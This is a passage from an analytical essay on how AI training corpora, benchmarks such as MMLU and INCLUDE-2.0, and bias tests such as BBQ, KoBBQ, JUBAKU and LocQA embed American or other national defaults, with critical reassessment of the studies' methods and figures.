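Nayeem and Rafiei found that all six pretraining corpora differed significantly from an even split between American and British forms, but there was little reason to expect an even split. About 244 million people in the United States speak English as their first language, compared with roughly 60 million in the United Kingdom. If native speakers in both countries wrote the same amount per person, about 80% of the text would be American. The 76% in the post-training data is slightly below that.

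The result changes if British English also represents other countries whose schools, courts and newspapers follow British conventions, as Nayeem and Rafiei suggest. Including people who speak English as an additional language, the United States has about 300 million English speakers, India 270 million and Nigeria 125 million. If these speakers and the British all wrote the same amount per person, about 40% of the text would be American, and 76% would be nearly double that share.

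The first baseline suits a comparison of two national varieties, and the second suits a claim about English speakers worldwide. Neither accounts for how much people publish online. An Indian who speaks English at work may write mainly in Hindi on the web, so 40% is probably lower than what a crawler would find. It may still be a reasonable target for a model meant for all English speakers.

### Does spelling reveal what a text is about?

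A corpus can contain far too much American spelling without assuming American customs. An American's guide to Madrid can explain in American spelling that nobody needs to tip, and a British newspaper can write about the American "labour market". Classifying pages by spelling would count a Filipino page about Manila's property laws as American, because people in the Philippines generally learn American spelling, and might count an Indian page about American visas as British.

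Some words on the list are poor evidence even of which variety of English the writer uses. British writers use "program" for software and "check" as a verb, and Oxford University Press has long preferred "organize" to "organise". British web designers have to type "color" in their code because CSS, the standard language for styling web pages, accepts only that spelling. This could inflate the American share in corpora that contain code, such as RedPajama and Dolma. Americans also use "lift" as a verb and "flat" as an adjective, which could inflate the British share. For one dataset of Reddit summaries, the researchers removed the pair "mail" and "post" because "post" usually meant something written online.

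DIALIGN may capture more of the social content, but partly by accident. It removes names of people, places and organisations, so "Chicago" doesn't count, but a phrase like "high school football" could still count as American because Americans write about the subject more often. The test with HuffPost and BBC passages can't separate the effect of subject matter from that of dialect, because the two outlets cover different countries and use different varieties of English.

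Researchers could test whether American spelling indicates American assumptions by using the sites in *AboutMe* that have a known country. They could record whether each page uses American or British spelling and whether it takes dollars, American laws or American holidays for granted. If American spelling usually came with American assumptions on sites from Ohio but not on sites from Manila, counting American spellings would exaggerate how much of a corpus takes American life for granted.

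## What general benchmarks and bias tests take for granted

American spelling is only a hint that a text takes American life for granted. Tests are better evidence, because an answer key can show which country its author had in mind, as in the question about sales tax on a shirt. Tests for social bias depend on the country even more, because their makers must decide which groups need protection and which stereotypes to include.

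### Bridegrooms, soap and ImageNet

For more than a decade, computer-vision researchers measured progress by accuracy on ImageNet. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) used web addresses and accompanying text to estimate where ImageNet's photographs came from. About 45% of the images they could locate came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. They could locate only a minority of the images, so the true shares are uncertain, but Open Images, a newer collection, was also skewed toward the United States, with 32% from there.

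To see whether this mattered, the team asked people in Hyderabad to find pictures of bridegrooms and other subjects from their own communities. A classifier trained on ImageNet tended to label the Indian bridegrooms as chain mail. The participants had trouble finding local pictures for some other categories, such as "infielder", a baseball position.

The team also compared how confidently a classifier recognised bridegrooms from different countries. It gave consistently high scores to American pictures, while its scores for pictures from Ethiopia and Pakistan varied widely. For some other labels, the scores were similar across countries. The study doesn't report overall accuracy by country, so it doesn't show how much worse the classifiers were in general on photographs from outside the United States.

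*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) measured the accuracy of six object-recognition systems, including those sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The test images came from Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries. An answer counted as correct if any of a system's five best guesses matched the object. Accuracy was about 15 percentage points higher for American homes than for homes in Somalia or Burkina Faso. All six systems mistook a photograph of soap in Nepal for food.

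Some of this gap comes from poverty. The systems were also about 10% less accurate for households living on less than $50 a month than for those living on more than $3,500. A wealthy family in Lagos may well own the same kind of liquid soap as a family in Chicago, so the systems' default home may have been prosperous as much as American.

The gap persisted in better models. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, tested 98 models on Dollar Street. Each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet corresponded to only about half a point on Dollar Street. The best model was 17 points more accurate on European photographs than on African ones, more than three times the gap for the weakest models.

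That last comparison may overstate the problem. Suppose a weak model recognises 10% of the objects in European homes and 5% of those in African homes, while a strong one recognises 70% and 53%. The gap has grown from 5 points to 17, but accuracy for African homes has risen from half the European figure to three quarters of it. In the actual results, accuracy improved in both regions, though nearly twice as fast in Europe. In early experiments, retraining only the last layer of a model on more representative photographs cut the gap by more than two thirds, which suggests that much of the problem was fixable.

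These results come from models that are no longer current. A more recent test, *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), covers cultural knowledge in models that handle both images and text. On questions with pictures, the models averaged 80.9% for the United States, 82.2% for China and 72.9% for Spain. The United States has no simple advantage here, and Spain is another example of a Western country on which models can do badly.

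Image collections have also changed. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) examined captions for 20 common subjects, such as houses and roads. In one very large collection, 15 countries accounted for 77.2% of the captions that specified a location. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) analysed five collections in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*. In four, the United States accounted for 14 to 21% of the captions they could assign to a country. In the fifth, Iceland came first with 10.2%, just ahead of the United States.

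These shares are far below ImageNet's 45%, but captions, like article titles, probably understate the default country's share. A tourist who photographs a waterfall in Iceland will probably name the country in the caption, while someone who posts a picture of a kitchen in Ohio has little reason to mention the United States.

### The American part of MMLU

MMLU is an exam-style benchmark with about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) investigated how many of these questions require knowledge of a particular place or culture. Their 200 annotators reviewed 50 questions from each subject, 2,850 in total. At least three people read each question and marked whether answering it required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect of English. The team classed a question as culturally sensitive if at least half of its annotators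 chose the same label from these three.

By this definition, 28% of the questions were culturally sensitive. Among those tied to a single region, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. Among those tied to a single culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture. About three quarters of the Western questions required knowledge of the United States. The United Kingdom came next, at 8%.

The share varied by subject, from 68% in the humanities to about 2% in science, technology and mathematics. The team took 50 questions from every subject, however many it had, so the share in the full test could be somewhat different.

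Many of these questions make their American context explicit. Some come from an American history exam. The Moral Scenarios questions all count as culturally sensitive, and their instructions mention "moral standards in the US". The United States is the unstated default in the selection of subjects. MMLU has a separate subject for American history but none for Indian or Nigerian history, and developers still report the overall score as a measure of general knowledge.

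### How much the rankings moved

Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models in 42 languages on the whole annotated sample, on only the culturally sensitive questions, and on only the remaining questions. With the sensitive questions, an average of 5.7 models per language changed rank, moving 7.3 places in total. With the remaining questions, an average of 3.4 models changed rank, moving 3.7 places in total. Most moves were small, although one model moved five places in Malagasy.

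Cultural content may distort rankings, as the team concludes, but the two sets of questions it compared also differed in size and subject. The non-sensitive questions made up 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them was bound to resemble the ranking for the whole. More than half of the much smaller sensitive set came from the humanities, so a model that is good at history and bad at chemistry would rank higher on it even without any special knowledge of the United States. A fairer comparison would use equal numbers of American and non-American questions from the same subjects.

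The choice of subjects affects the scores too. In the full set, models did better on the culturally sensitive questions than on the others, probably because the others included more science and medicine. In a smaller version with 200 questions of each kind per language, models did worse on the culturally sensitive ones.

### Why translation keeps the country

To test a model in Hindi or Swahili, developers have often just translated MMLU. Translators have to keep the facts in each question the same for the answer key to remain correct, so a question about the powers of the American Senate is still about the American Senate in the Hindi version. A model can therefore improve its Hindi score by learning more about American government, and an Indian developer may take this as progress for Indian users.

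Translating a question can make its expected answer wrong. An English question about the legal drinking age might lead a reader to think of the United States, where 21 is correct. In German, the same question is more naturally about Germany, where people can buy beer at 16 and spirits at 18. A model that sensibly answers for Germany will be marked wrong if the expected answer is still 21.

Better translation can't remove a benchmark's American content. Singh and colleagues recruited professional and volunteer annotators, who edited 36.9% of the machine translations they reviewed. The edits corrected the language but left that content in place, which is why the team recommends reporting separate scores for the culturally sensitive questions.

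Scoring rules can also favour one country's conventions. In DROP, a reading test, a model writes a short answer and gets full credit only if it matches the key. Nayeem and Rafiei took correct answers and changed only the spelling, date format or time format, for example writing "colour" instead of "color". The share that matched exactly fell from 100% to 33.3%. They seem to have used few answers, since the margin of error is wide. They also chose answers that could be rewritten in this way, so the effect on a model's overall score would be much smaller. Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU avoid the problem because the model only picks a letter.

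### Questions written locally

The alternative to translation is to collect questions in each country. Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *INCLUDE*, did this for 44 languages, mainly with local exams. Its successor covers 91 languages and 86 countries, with more than 220,000 questions from sources such as school exams, professional certificates and driving tests. In Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, the questions fall into four groups:

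- **Region-agnostic** questions have the same answer everywhere, as in mathematics.
- **Region-conditional** questions have different answers in different places, such as a speed limit or the voting age.
- **Region-anchored** questions concern widely documented facts about a place, such as a major battle.
- **Region-embedded** questions depend on knowledge found mainly in local sources, such as the name of a traditional instrument.

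OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sorted the questions into groups. Its choices matched human annotators' 76% of the time, so the boundaries between the groups are rather blurred.

All the models did worse on region-embedded questions than on region-anchored ones, by an average of 14.5 points for the four strongest commercial models. On 13.6% of the questions about local facts, the models as a group did no better than chance in either English or the original language. Among countries with many questions, this share was highest for Ghana and Nigeria.

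Every question also has an English translation, so the results may show whether models assume a default country. A driving question in Greek is probably about Greece or Cyprus, but the same question in English could be about almost any country unless it names one. If models then apply another country's rules, translation into English should lower their scores more on region-conditional questions than on region-agnostic ones. The table shows how many percentage points the commercial models lost, calculated from the published averages.

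| Model | Region-agnostic | Region-conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.6 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −1.1 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.0 | 8.2 |

The weaker open models usually did better in English, but they gained less on the region-conditional questions. The pattern holds for all 23 models in the published results. We would expect it if English removed a clue about the country, but it doesn't show which country the models assumed instead. Another explanation may be that legal and political terms are harder to translate than mathematics. LocQA, whose questions don't name a country, is a more direct test.

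### Can any dataset measure general ability?

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that responding to the US focus of benchmarks by adding more countries will never produce a general test. Their title comes from a *Sesame Street* book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms are an arbitrary jumble, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside, so adding rooms would not make the museum complete.

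Raji and colleagues base their argument on construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what its users say it measures. A meaningful test of "general visual ability" needs a principled account of which abilities matter and a selection of tasks that represents them. They find neither in the best-known benchmarks. ImageNet's categories come from WordNet, an English dictionary database built for another purpose, and range from breeds of dog to "New Zealand beach". To build GLUE, a set of tasks meant to test general language understanding, its creators asked colleagues for suggestions, received 30, and narrowed them down partly by practical concerns such as licensing.

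The people who collect and label the examples also work in a particular place and language. GLUE tests only English, but its name refers to language in general. Raji and colleagues think that claiming generality makes such limits worse, because it gives a benchmark's makers an excuse not to report them. They prefer benchmarks for specific, clearly described tasks, along with other methods such as audits and the study of individual errors.

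Critics of general benchmarks don't deny that benchmarks are useful, and a defender could build on that concession. A developer choosing between two models may only need to know which is better. If the model that scores higher on American questions usually scores higher on Kenyan ones too, an American test is enough for that choice, whether or not we call it general.

Good evidence supports this reply. Accuracy on ImageNet explained 93% of the variation between models in accuracy on Dollar Street. On INCLUDE-2.0, models' rankings in individual languages correlated strongly with their overall ranking. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best model overall, was also the best in 55 of the 91 languages. Another model scored higher in the other 36, but the difference was statistically significant in only eight.

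However, I would apply this reply only to rankings. Results on ImageNet and Dollar Street were correlated, but there was still a 17-point gap between Europe and Africa. A clinic in Accra deciding whether a model is good enough to use learns little from knowing that it beat its rivals. The clinic needs the model's score on Ghanaian questions, which INCLUDE-2.0 suggests could be disappointing.

### American law in fairness tests

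To test whether a system treats some groups worse than others, fairness researchers need data that records which groups people belong to. Adult and COMPAS, the two datasets used most often in the FAccT papers, both follow American categories. Adult contains census data for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and its race column has separate values for white, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, and Native American people. COMPAS contains records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with scores for their risk of reoffending. The best-known analysis of it, by the news organisation ProPublica, compared Black and white defendants.

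These are sensible choices for the United States. But a researcher who invents a way to make predictions fairer often demonstrates it on one of these datasets and presents it as a general method. It may never have been tested on data from a society with hundreds of relevant groups, or from one whose records leave out the group that matters most.

American law has also influenced how researchers define fairness. One common measure, disparate impact, comes from a guideline for American employers. It compares an employer's selection rates for different groups, and treats a ratio below 80% as a warning sign. If a company hires 30% of white applicants and 21% of Black applicants, the ratio is 21/30, or 70%, and the company may have to justify its hiring methods.

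The same calculation can give a strange result in India, whose constitution allows quotas, known as reservations, for groups that have suffered discrimination. Suppose a college reserves 30 of its 100 places, and 200 people apply for the reserved places and 800 for the others. The success rates are 15% and 8.75%. The second rate is 58% of the first, so the American rule would flag the quota as possible discrimination against the 800, but an Indian court might consider the quota a remedy for discrimination.

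In *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?*, Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues (2026) argue that testers often use the majority group's results as the standard and treat every difference from them as a deficiency. Their position paper has no new data. Using the majority as a reference seems harmless when the task is to recognise speech equally well for everyone, but it is a more serious problem when the groups disagree about the right answer.

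### What changes in India

Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, interviewed 36 researchers, activists, lawyers and other experts who had worked with marginalised Indian communities or on social justice. They found gaps in American fairness research that went beyond a few missing categories.

Caste is the clearest omission. It is a ranked social identity assigned at birth, with Dalits, about 17% of India's population, at the bottom. A lender that never asks about caste could still discriminate, because its software may infer caste from a surname, occupation or diet. The same details can reveal religion. American researchers often use census lists of names to study this kind of indirect discrimination, but Sambasivan and colleagues report that no comparable large dataset of Indian names was readily available.

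Methods that work in the United States can also mislead in India. Because of past segregation, an American postcode is often a good guide to its residents' race and wealth, whereas an Indian postcode may contain both a slum and luxury flats.

The data may also not describe the people it is supposed to. At the time of the study, half of Indians had no internet access, and those without it were mainly women, rural people and members of indigenous communities. Women often borrowed phones from relatives, and male heads of household sometimes answered surveys on women's behalf. A dataset could therefore contain equal numbers of men and women even though men gave many of the women's answers. A standard fairness test comparing the two groups would show similar results and fail to detect the problem.

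Local data does not necessarily help either. One company retrained a Western face-recognition system on photographs of Indian film stars to make it less biased for police use. These stars are overwhelmingly fair-skinned, so the new training data was unrepresentative too.

Fairness research also tends to assume that somebody will act on its results, but measuring an error rate does little for people who have no court, regulator or company that will hear their complaint. In the United States, studies of errors in face recognition contributed to bans and pauses in its use. Sambasivan and colleagues attribute this to conditions such as public data, critical journalists, officials with some knowledge of the technology, and companies that respond to complaints. Their interviewees thought these conditions were much weaker in India. One described a blind passenger who wanted to pay for a ride electronically.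 The driver insisted on cash and left, and the passenger had no way to report it. Another said that when a central computer stops a family's welfare payments, the family may not know whom to ask.

This evidence comes from experts' accounts, so it doesn't show how common each problem is, and some details have probably changed since 2021. But a developer would need to check the assumptions it identifies before using an American fairness test in India.

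### Adapting a bias test for Korea

BBQ, which American researchers released in 2022, tests whether language models rely on stereotypes. Each item has a short story about two people, a question and three possible answers. In one version, the story doesn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that names one of the people may be relying on a stereotype. In another version, the story gives the answer, so a model that always refuses to choose gets it wrong. The test's social categories largely follow those protected by American employment law, and its stereotypes were documented in the United States.

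Jiho Jin and colleagues adapted BBQ for South Korea in 2024 and called the result KoBBQ. They sorted BBQ's items into those they could keep after careful translation, those that needed a different target group and those they had to drop. The items in the table are invented examples of these decisions.

| Decision | Item | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | A 25-year-old and an 80-year-old are at a meeting. Who forgot the time? | Koreans know the stereotype about older people, so only names and details need to change. |
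| Change | A Mexican and a Canadian apply for a job. Who has no work permit? | Koreans may hold the stereotype about migrants, but about other nationalities. |
| Drop | A Mormon and a Methodist are neighbours. Who has several wives? | Few Koreans are likely to hold any stereotype about Mormons. |

The middle row takes the most work. The item is useful only if "Mexican" is replaced with a nationality that Koreans associate with illegal work, so Jin and colleagues surveyed Koreans about which stereotypes exist and which groups they concern.

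Even perfectly adapting every American item would have left gaps, so the team added four categories that BBQ lacked: region of origin within the country, educational background, family structure and political orientation. The finished test had 268 templates in 12 categories, and models' bias scores on it differed from their scores on a machine translation of BBQ.

A plain translation of BBQ into Korean can make a model look less biased than it is. Suppose that 40 of 100 translated items concern stereotypes that Koreans don't hold, and a Korean model answers all of these without bias. On the other 60 it gives 30 biased answers. Its overall rate of bias is 30%, but its rate on the stereotypes that Koreans do hold is 50%. The test also doesn't measure bias on Korean stereotypes that BBQ left out.

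### A Japanese test written from scratch

*JUBAKU* (Shiotani, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) is based on Japanese culture instead of an American test. Six native Japanese annotators wrote short conversations between a user and an assistant, each with a biased and an unbiased reply. In one, a user called Toshiki Sato wants to greet a white exchange student. The biased reply suggests a greeting in English, on the assumption that a white student speaks English, while the unbiased reply suggests one in Japanese.

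On one bias test, nine Japanese models chose the unbiased reply 23% of the time on average, with scores ranging from 13% to 33%. Guessing would give 50%, and Japanese people who took the test scored 91%. The same models typically scored between 50% and just over 80% on three bias tests adapted from English.

The annotators built JUBAKU adversarially, selecting items that fooled OpenAI's GPT-4o. They kept a draft if GPT-4o chose the biased reply. If not, they could revise it up to three times, and they discarded it if GPT-4o still chose the unbiased reply. The nine Japanese models took no part in the selection, but models often make similar mistakes, so the selection was bound to lower their scores too. When the team compared items before and after revision, the revisions lowered the scores of other models as well as GPT-4o's. The Japanese models' scores on JUBAKU therefore don't establish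 that the adapted tests missed most of the models' bias.

The 23% shows that models can do well on adapted tests and still have serious weaknesses on Japanese material, but it is not an estimate of how often Japanese users will meet a biased answer. The human score is also less comparable to the models' scores than it looks, because the team asked people to find the unbiased reply and asked models to choose the more appropriate one. Someone might recognise the greeting in English as an assumption and still consider it appropriate.

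JUBAKU differs from the adapted tests in both its Japanese content and its adversarial construction, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Researchers could separate them by putting the adapted items through the same adversarial process with GPT-4o. If the models' scores on those items also fell to about 23%, the Japanese content would explain little of the difference.

Annotators had to revise items more times to fool GPT-4o on race and religion, which are prominent in American debates about bias, than on ethnicity and region within a Japanese context. This difference could be chance, since there were only 152 original items across ten categories. It could also mean that developers have trained models hardest against the prejudices that American tests measure.

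## Which country a model assumes when none is named

INCLUDE-2.0 suggests that models may assume a country when a question does not indicate one, but it does not show which country they assume. Researchers can investigate this with locale-ambiguous questions, whose correct answers depend on a country that the question does not name, such as "What is the national emergency phone number?" A model can ask where the user is, list numbers for several countries, or infer the country from the language of the question. If it replies only "911" to someone writing in Italian, it has probably treated the United States as the default country.

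*Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar mistake in OpenAI's older models. When asked in languages other than English about subjects such as holidays and songs, the models often gave answers from English-speaking cultures. GPT-4 did this most, although it was more capable than the earlier text-davinci-003, which did it least. Prompts that drew attention to culture reduced the problem considerably.

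### How LocQA counts American answers

*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) introduced LocQA, a larger test with the same 44 questions in 12 languages, on subjects such as electric plugs, parental leave and the minimum age for a driver's license. For each language, annotators recorded the right answers for countries with at least a million native speakers. Spanish has 20 such countries, including the United States, while Japanese has one. Countries such as Switzerland count once for each language, which brings the total to 49 locales and 2,156 answers (44 × 49).

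The translators avoided words that would reveal the country. In Hebrew, for instance, they used the general word for a parliament instead of "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

The team asked 32 models the questions without giving them instructions or examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash then identified which of the recorded answers each response presented as correct. People checked 80 of these judgements and agreed with 92% of them.

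The main measure, $B_{US}$, is the observed rate of American answers minus the expected rate. For a language $L$, the formula is:

$$B_{US} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q}\mathbb{I}\big(A_{US}\in M(q,L)\big) - \frac{1}{|Q||C_L|}\sum_{q,\,c}\mathbb{I}\big(A_{US}=A(q,c)\big)$$

Here $Q$ is the set of questions, $C_L$ is the set of countries recorded for the language, $M(q,L)$ is the model's response, $A(q,c)$ is the right answer in country $c$, and $A_{US}$ is the American answer. $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The second term allows for cases where the American answer is also the local one.

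Suppose a model answers ten questions in Italian and includes the American answer in five of its responses. For two of the questions, the correct answer for Italy matches the American one. The observed rate is 5/10 and the expected rate is 2/10, so $B_{US}$ is 0.3. When a language is spoken in several countries, a question can count as a partial coincidence. If the American answer is right in 5 of the 20 Spanish-speaking countries, that question adds 0.25 to the sum of coincidences.

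The team calculated the score for each of the 11 non-English languages and averaged the results, giving each language equal weight.

### American answers in eleven other languages

On average, 50% of responses included the American answer, compared with an expected rate of 26%, so the mean score was 0.24. Scores ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3, a model from the United Arab Emirates, to 0.42 for xAI's Grok 4. The table shows how the American answers appeared, excluding those that were also the right local answer.

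| Type | Share of responses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 17.5% | Asked in Korean for an international phone code, a model gives South Korea's but adds the American one. |
| Selection | 8.7% | Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, a model gives 911, which works in Mexico but is not Spain's number. |
| Erasure | 6.5% | Asked in French when the constitution was signed, a model gives the date of the American one. |
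| Framing | 1.4% | Asked in Spanish how many forms verbs have, a model explains Spanish by comparing it with English. |

About half of these cases are intrusions, in which the user still gets the right local answer. Erasure is much more serious, because the American answer replaces the local one, but it happened in only about one response in 15. Selection is harder to judge, because a reply of 911 would help someone in Mexico City but not someone in Madrid, and Mexico has far more Spanish speakers than Spain.

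The questions themselves may account for some of the American answers. One asks when the declaration of independence was signed. France has no such document, so a French speaker might well assume the question means the American one. LocQA treats "not applicable" as the right answer for such countries, and a model that replies "1776" raises its $B_{US}$. This question belongs to the group about the state and the country, which had the highest score of the five groups, at 0.30. Questions about law, such as whether people can carry pepper spray, scored 0.05.

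Another group, with a score of 0.23, is about language. It includes a question about the longest word in the dictionary, and the "American" answer is an English word. A model that gives this word to a German speaker has assumed the wrong language, but its answer doesn't show that it assumed the United States rather than Britain.

### What a high score means

A model can have a high $B_{US}$ without ever being wrong. The table applies the formula to four invented models that answer the ten Italian questions from the earlier example.

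| What the model does | Responses with the American answer | Wrong answers | $B_{US}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives only the Italian answer | 2 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Replaces three Italian answers with American ones | 5 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Always gives both answers | 10 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Always asks which country the user means | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |

The third model scores far worse than the second, although only the second misleads anyone. The third model's answers might annoy an Italian who has no interest in American plugs, but that is a much smaller problem than misleading someone.

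Real models show a similar pattern. When Mor-Lan and colleagues compared models before and after post-training, those that began to list more answers also had larger increases in $B_{US}$, with a correlation of 0.95. Models that avoid giving a concrete answer score lower. Gemini classified 18.2% of responses as containing neither an American answer nor a correct local one, and this share ranged from 5% to 51% across models. The ranking of models stayed fairly similar when the team excluded these responses. Still, a model could score near zero either by reliably giving local answers or by often hedging or asking for more information.

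A bigger weakness is that the team did not calculate the same score for any other foreign country. In the Korean example, the model listed Japan's phone code as well as the American one, but only the American code counted. A model might also tell a Hebrew speaker that the weekend is Friday and Saturday in Israel and Saturday and Sunday in most other countries. LocQA would count the second part as an American answer, although it is also true of Germany and Brazil.

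LocQA therefore gives good evidence that models mention American answers more often than the language of the question justifies, but it doesn't establish that they favour the United States over other prominent countries. The annotators also recorded British and Japanese answers to the same questions, so this could be tested. If a British version of the score were also about 0.2, much of the apparent American default would be a tendency to list well-known countries.

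### When the user names the country

The team repeated the test with the country stated, in the form "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" For each model, they calculated what share of its errors were the American answer. This share tended to be higher for more accurate models, with a correlation of 0.49 across all the models and 0.64 among those that answered more than 70% of the questions correctly. Mor-Lan and colleagues conclude that the American default persists as models improve.

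American answers can make up a larger share of a model's mistakes even when there are fewer of them. If a weak model makes 40 mistakes, 10 of which are American answers, and a strong model makes 10 mistakes, 4 of which are American answers, the American share rises from 25% to 40% while the number of wrong American answers falls by more than half. The result still suggests that, as models improve, other mistakes decline faster than American ones. These American errors are the same kind as ChatGPT's answer about the restaurant in Madrid.

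### Questions in English

$B_{US}$ leaves out English because the American answer is right for so many English speakers. To compare countries within a language, Mor-Lan and colleagues instead divided each country's share of the matching answers by the share expected from the answer key. A score above 1 means that models favour the country. In English, models favoured the United States and under-represented South Africa, New Zealand and Australia.

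Population explains part of this. Across languages with more than one country, a country with ten times as many speakers as another scored about 0.19 higher on average, and population accounted for 41% of the variation. The United States would therefore have an advantage in English even if models had no special preference for it. But LocQA's English answers cover only seven countries and leave out India and Nigeria, which have two of the largest English-speaking populations.

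Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, provide the comparison country that LocQA lacks. They wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", and gave them to four American and three Chinese models in English and Mandarin. They ran each prompt alone, with an instruction to be helpful, and with an instruction to give only one answer. A bilingual annotator labelled all 2,520 responses by the country whose rules each mainly used. A second person labelled 150 of them and agreed on 83%.

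The table gives the percentage of responses based mainly on American or Chinese rules.

| Models | Prompt language | No instruction: US | No instruction: China | One answer only: US | One answer only: China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | English | 29.2 | 0.4 | 69.6 | 0.8 |
| American | Mandarin | 0.8 | 42.9 | 0.0 | 58.8 |
| Chinese | English | 16.1 | 7.8 | 81.1 | 0.6 |
| Chinese | Mandarin | 1.1 | 61.7 | 5.6 | 46.1 |

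With no added instruction, models usually answered English prompts by comparing several countries or explaining general principles. When they had to give one answer, they used American rules in 74.5% of their responses to English prompts, and the Chinese models did so more often than the American ones. The country a model assumes therefore seems to depend more on the language of the prompt than on where the developer is based.

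China was the stronger default in open-ended answers. Models applied Chinese rules to Mandarin prompts more often than they applied American rules to English prompts. A student from Taiwan or Singapore who asks in Mandarin could therefore get the wrong country's rules without any American bias.

Only about 1% of responses to Mandarin prompts without an added instruction were based mainly on American rules. This is far below what LocQA's figures might lead us to expect, but LocQA counts an American answer anywhere in a response, while Wang and Suresh recorded only the main country. Their prompts also resemble LocQA's legal questions, which had a low $B_{US}$. Mandarin is also more closely tied to a single country than Spanish or Arabic is, so it may be an unusually clear clue to the country.

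Both studies use questions that researchers designed to be ambiguous, whereas *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) uses English questions that people had put to chatbots. It tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and counted a failure when a response assumed American laws, institutions or norms although the question gave no sign of a country. The failure rate was 9.13% without web search and 13.13% with it. The study tested only whether search reduced the rate for each model, so it doesn't establish that search increased the rate.

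The rate is lower partly because many real questions, such as a request for foods high in protein, have much the same answer everywhere. It could be much higher among questions about tax or employment. But some of the people who asked these questions were presumably American, so an American answer was right for them.

### When models have to choose a place

LocQA's questions mostly concern facts. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) asked models about culture and found the United States less dominant. Their dataset, CROQ, has 1,320 questions in each of 24 languages. Examples include "What traditional dances exist?" and "What is the role of neighbors?" Each prompt left the place unspecified and told the model to choose one. GPT-4o mini then extracted the countries from the responses, with 98% accuracy in a manual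 check.

The team tested eight models, several of them small or already dated. The second column of the table shows references to countries where the prompt's language is official, as a percentage of responses. The other columns show references to Japan, excluding responses in Japanese, and to the United States, excluding responses in English.

| Model | Countries of the prompt language | Japan | United States |
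|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 811 | 944 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 1,493 | 1,493 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65% | 1,601 | 1,200 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 2,701 | 1,074 |
| Command R | 43% | 936 | 2,064 |
| Magistral Small | 73% | 1,754 | 1,254 |
| Qwen3-Next | 71% | 1,861 | 483 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69% | 2,104 | 1,006 |

Models mostly inferred the country from the language. Among the remaining countries, Japan led in five models and the United States in two, and the two tied exactly in Gemini. The paper says in one place that six models preferred Japan, presumably counting the tie.

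The counting method exaggerates Japan's overall lead. The table lists 13,261 references to Japan and 9,518 to the United States, but the American total leaves out English prompts, while Japan's includes 2,893 references from them. In the 22 languages other than English and Japanese, Japan's lead shrinks to 10,368 against 8,782, and each country leads in 11 languages. Japan leads in Chinese, Spanish and Russian, for example, and the United States in Korean, Persian and Swahili.

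In English, where an American default should be strongest, the models mentioned the United States only 2,028 times, well behind Japan. English prompts also produced the lowest share of references to countries where the prompt's language is spoken, at 31%, compared with 83% for Assamese, a language of north-eastern India. English seems to be a weak clue to the country, so it constrains the models' choice less.

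The results also varied by topic. The United States led in geography and the economy, and Japan fell to third or fourth place in politics and history. CROQ shows that models do not always turn to the United States when no country is named. This does not contradict LocQA, because picking a place for a question about traditional dances is a very different task from giving an emergency number.

### What post-training changes

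Mor-Lan and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions, as did the CROQ team. For LocQA, the comparison covered open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each question followed three examples whose answers are the same everywhere, such as 2 + 2 = 4, to show the base models how to respond. In every model family, the post-trained versions had a higher $B_{US}$. They also tended to spread their answers more evenly among the countries that share a language.

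Mor-Lan and colleagues describe the rise in $B_{US}$ as a downside of post-training. They suggest that models learn to be helpful by offering several possible answers, often including one for the United States. This fits the strong correlation between $B_{US}$ and the number of answers listed, and it means the higher scores don't show that post-training made models more likely to replace a local answer with an American one.

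This problem affects the CROQ comparison less, because its prompts asked for a place. The comparison covered eight pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, in English only. After post-training, references to Japan rose in all eight models, from an average of 148 to 341. References to the United States rose in four models and fell in the other four, and the average rose from 299 to 343.

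Even that small increase for the United States may be misleading, because the base models gave no usable place for an average of 243 questions, compared with 13 for the post-trained versions. As a share of usable responses, references to the United States fell slightly, from about 28% to 26%, while those to Japan rose from about 14% to 26%. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues write that post-training sharply increases the focus on both countries, but their figures support this much better for Japan than for the United States.

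Post-trained models also named more countries in total, 149 on average instead of 116, while spreading their references less evenly. The team measured this with normalised entropy:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\log p_i$$

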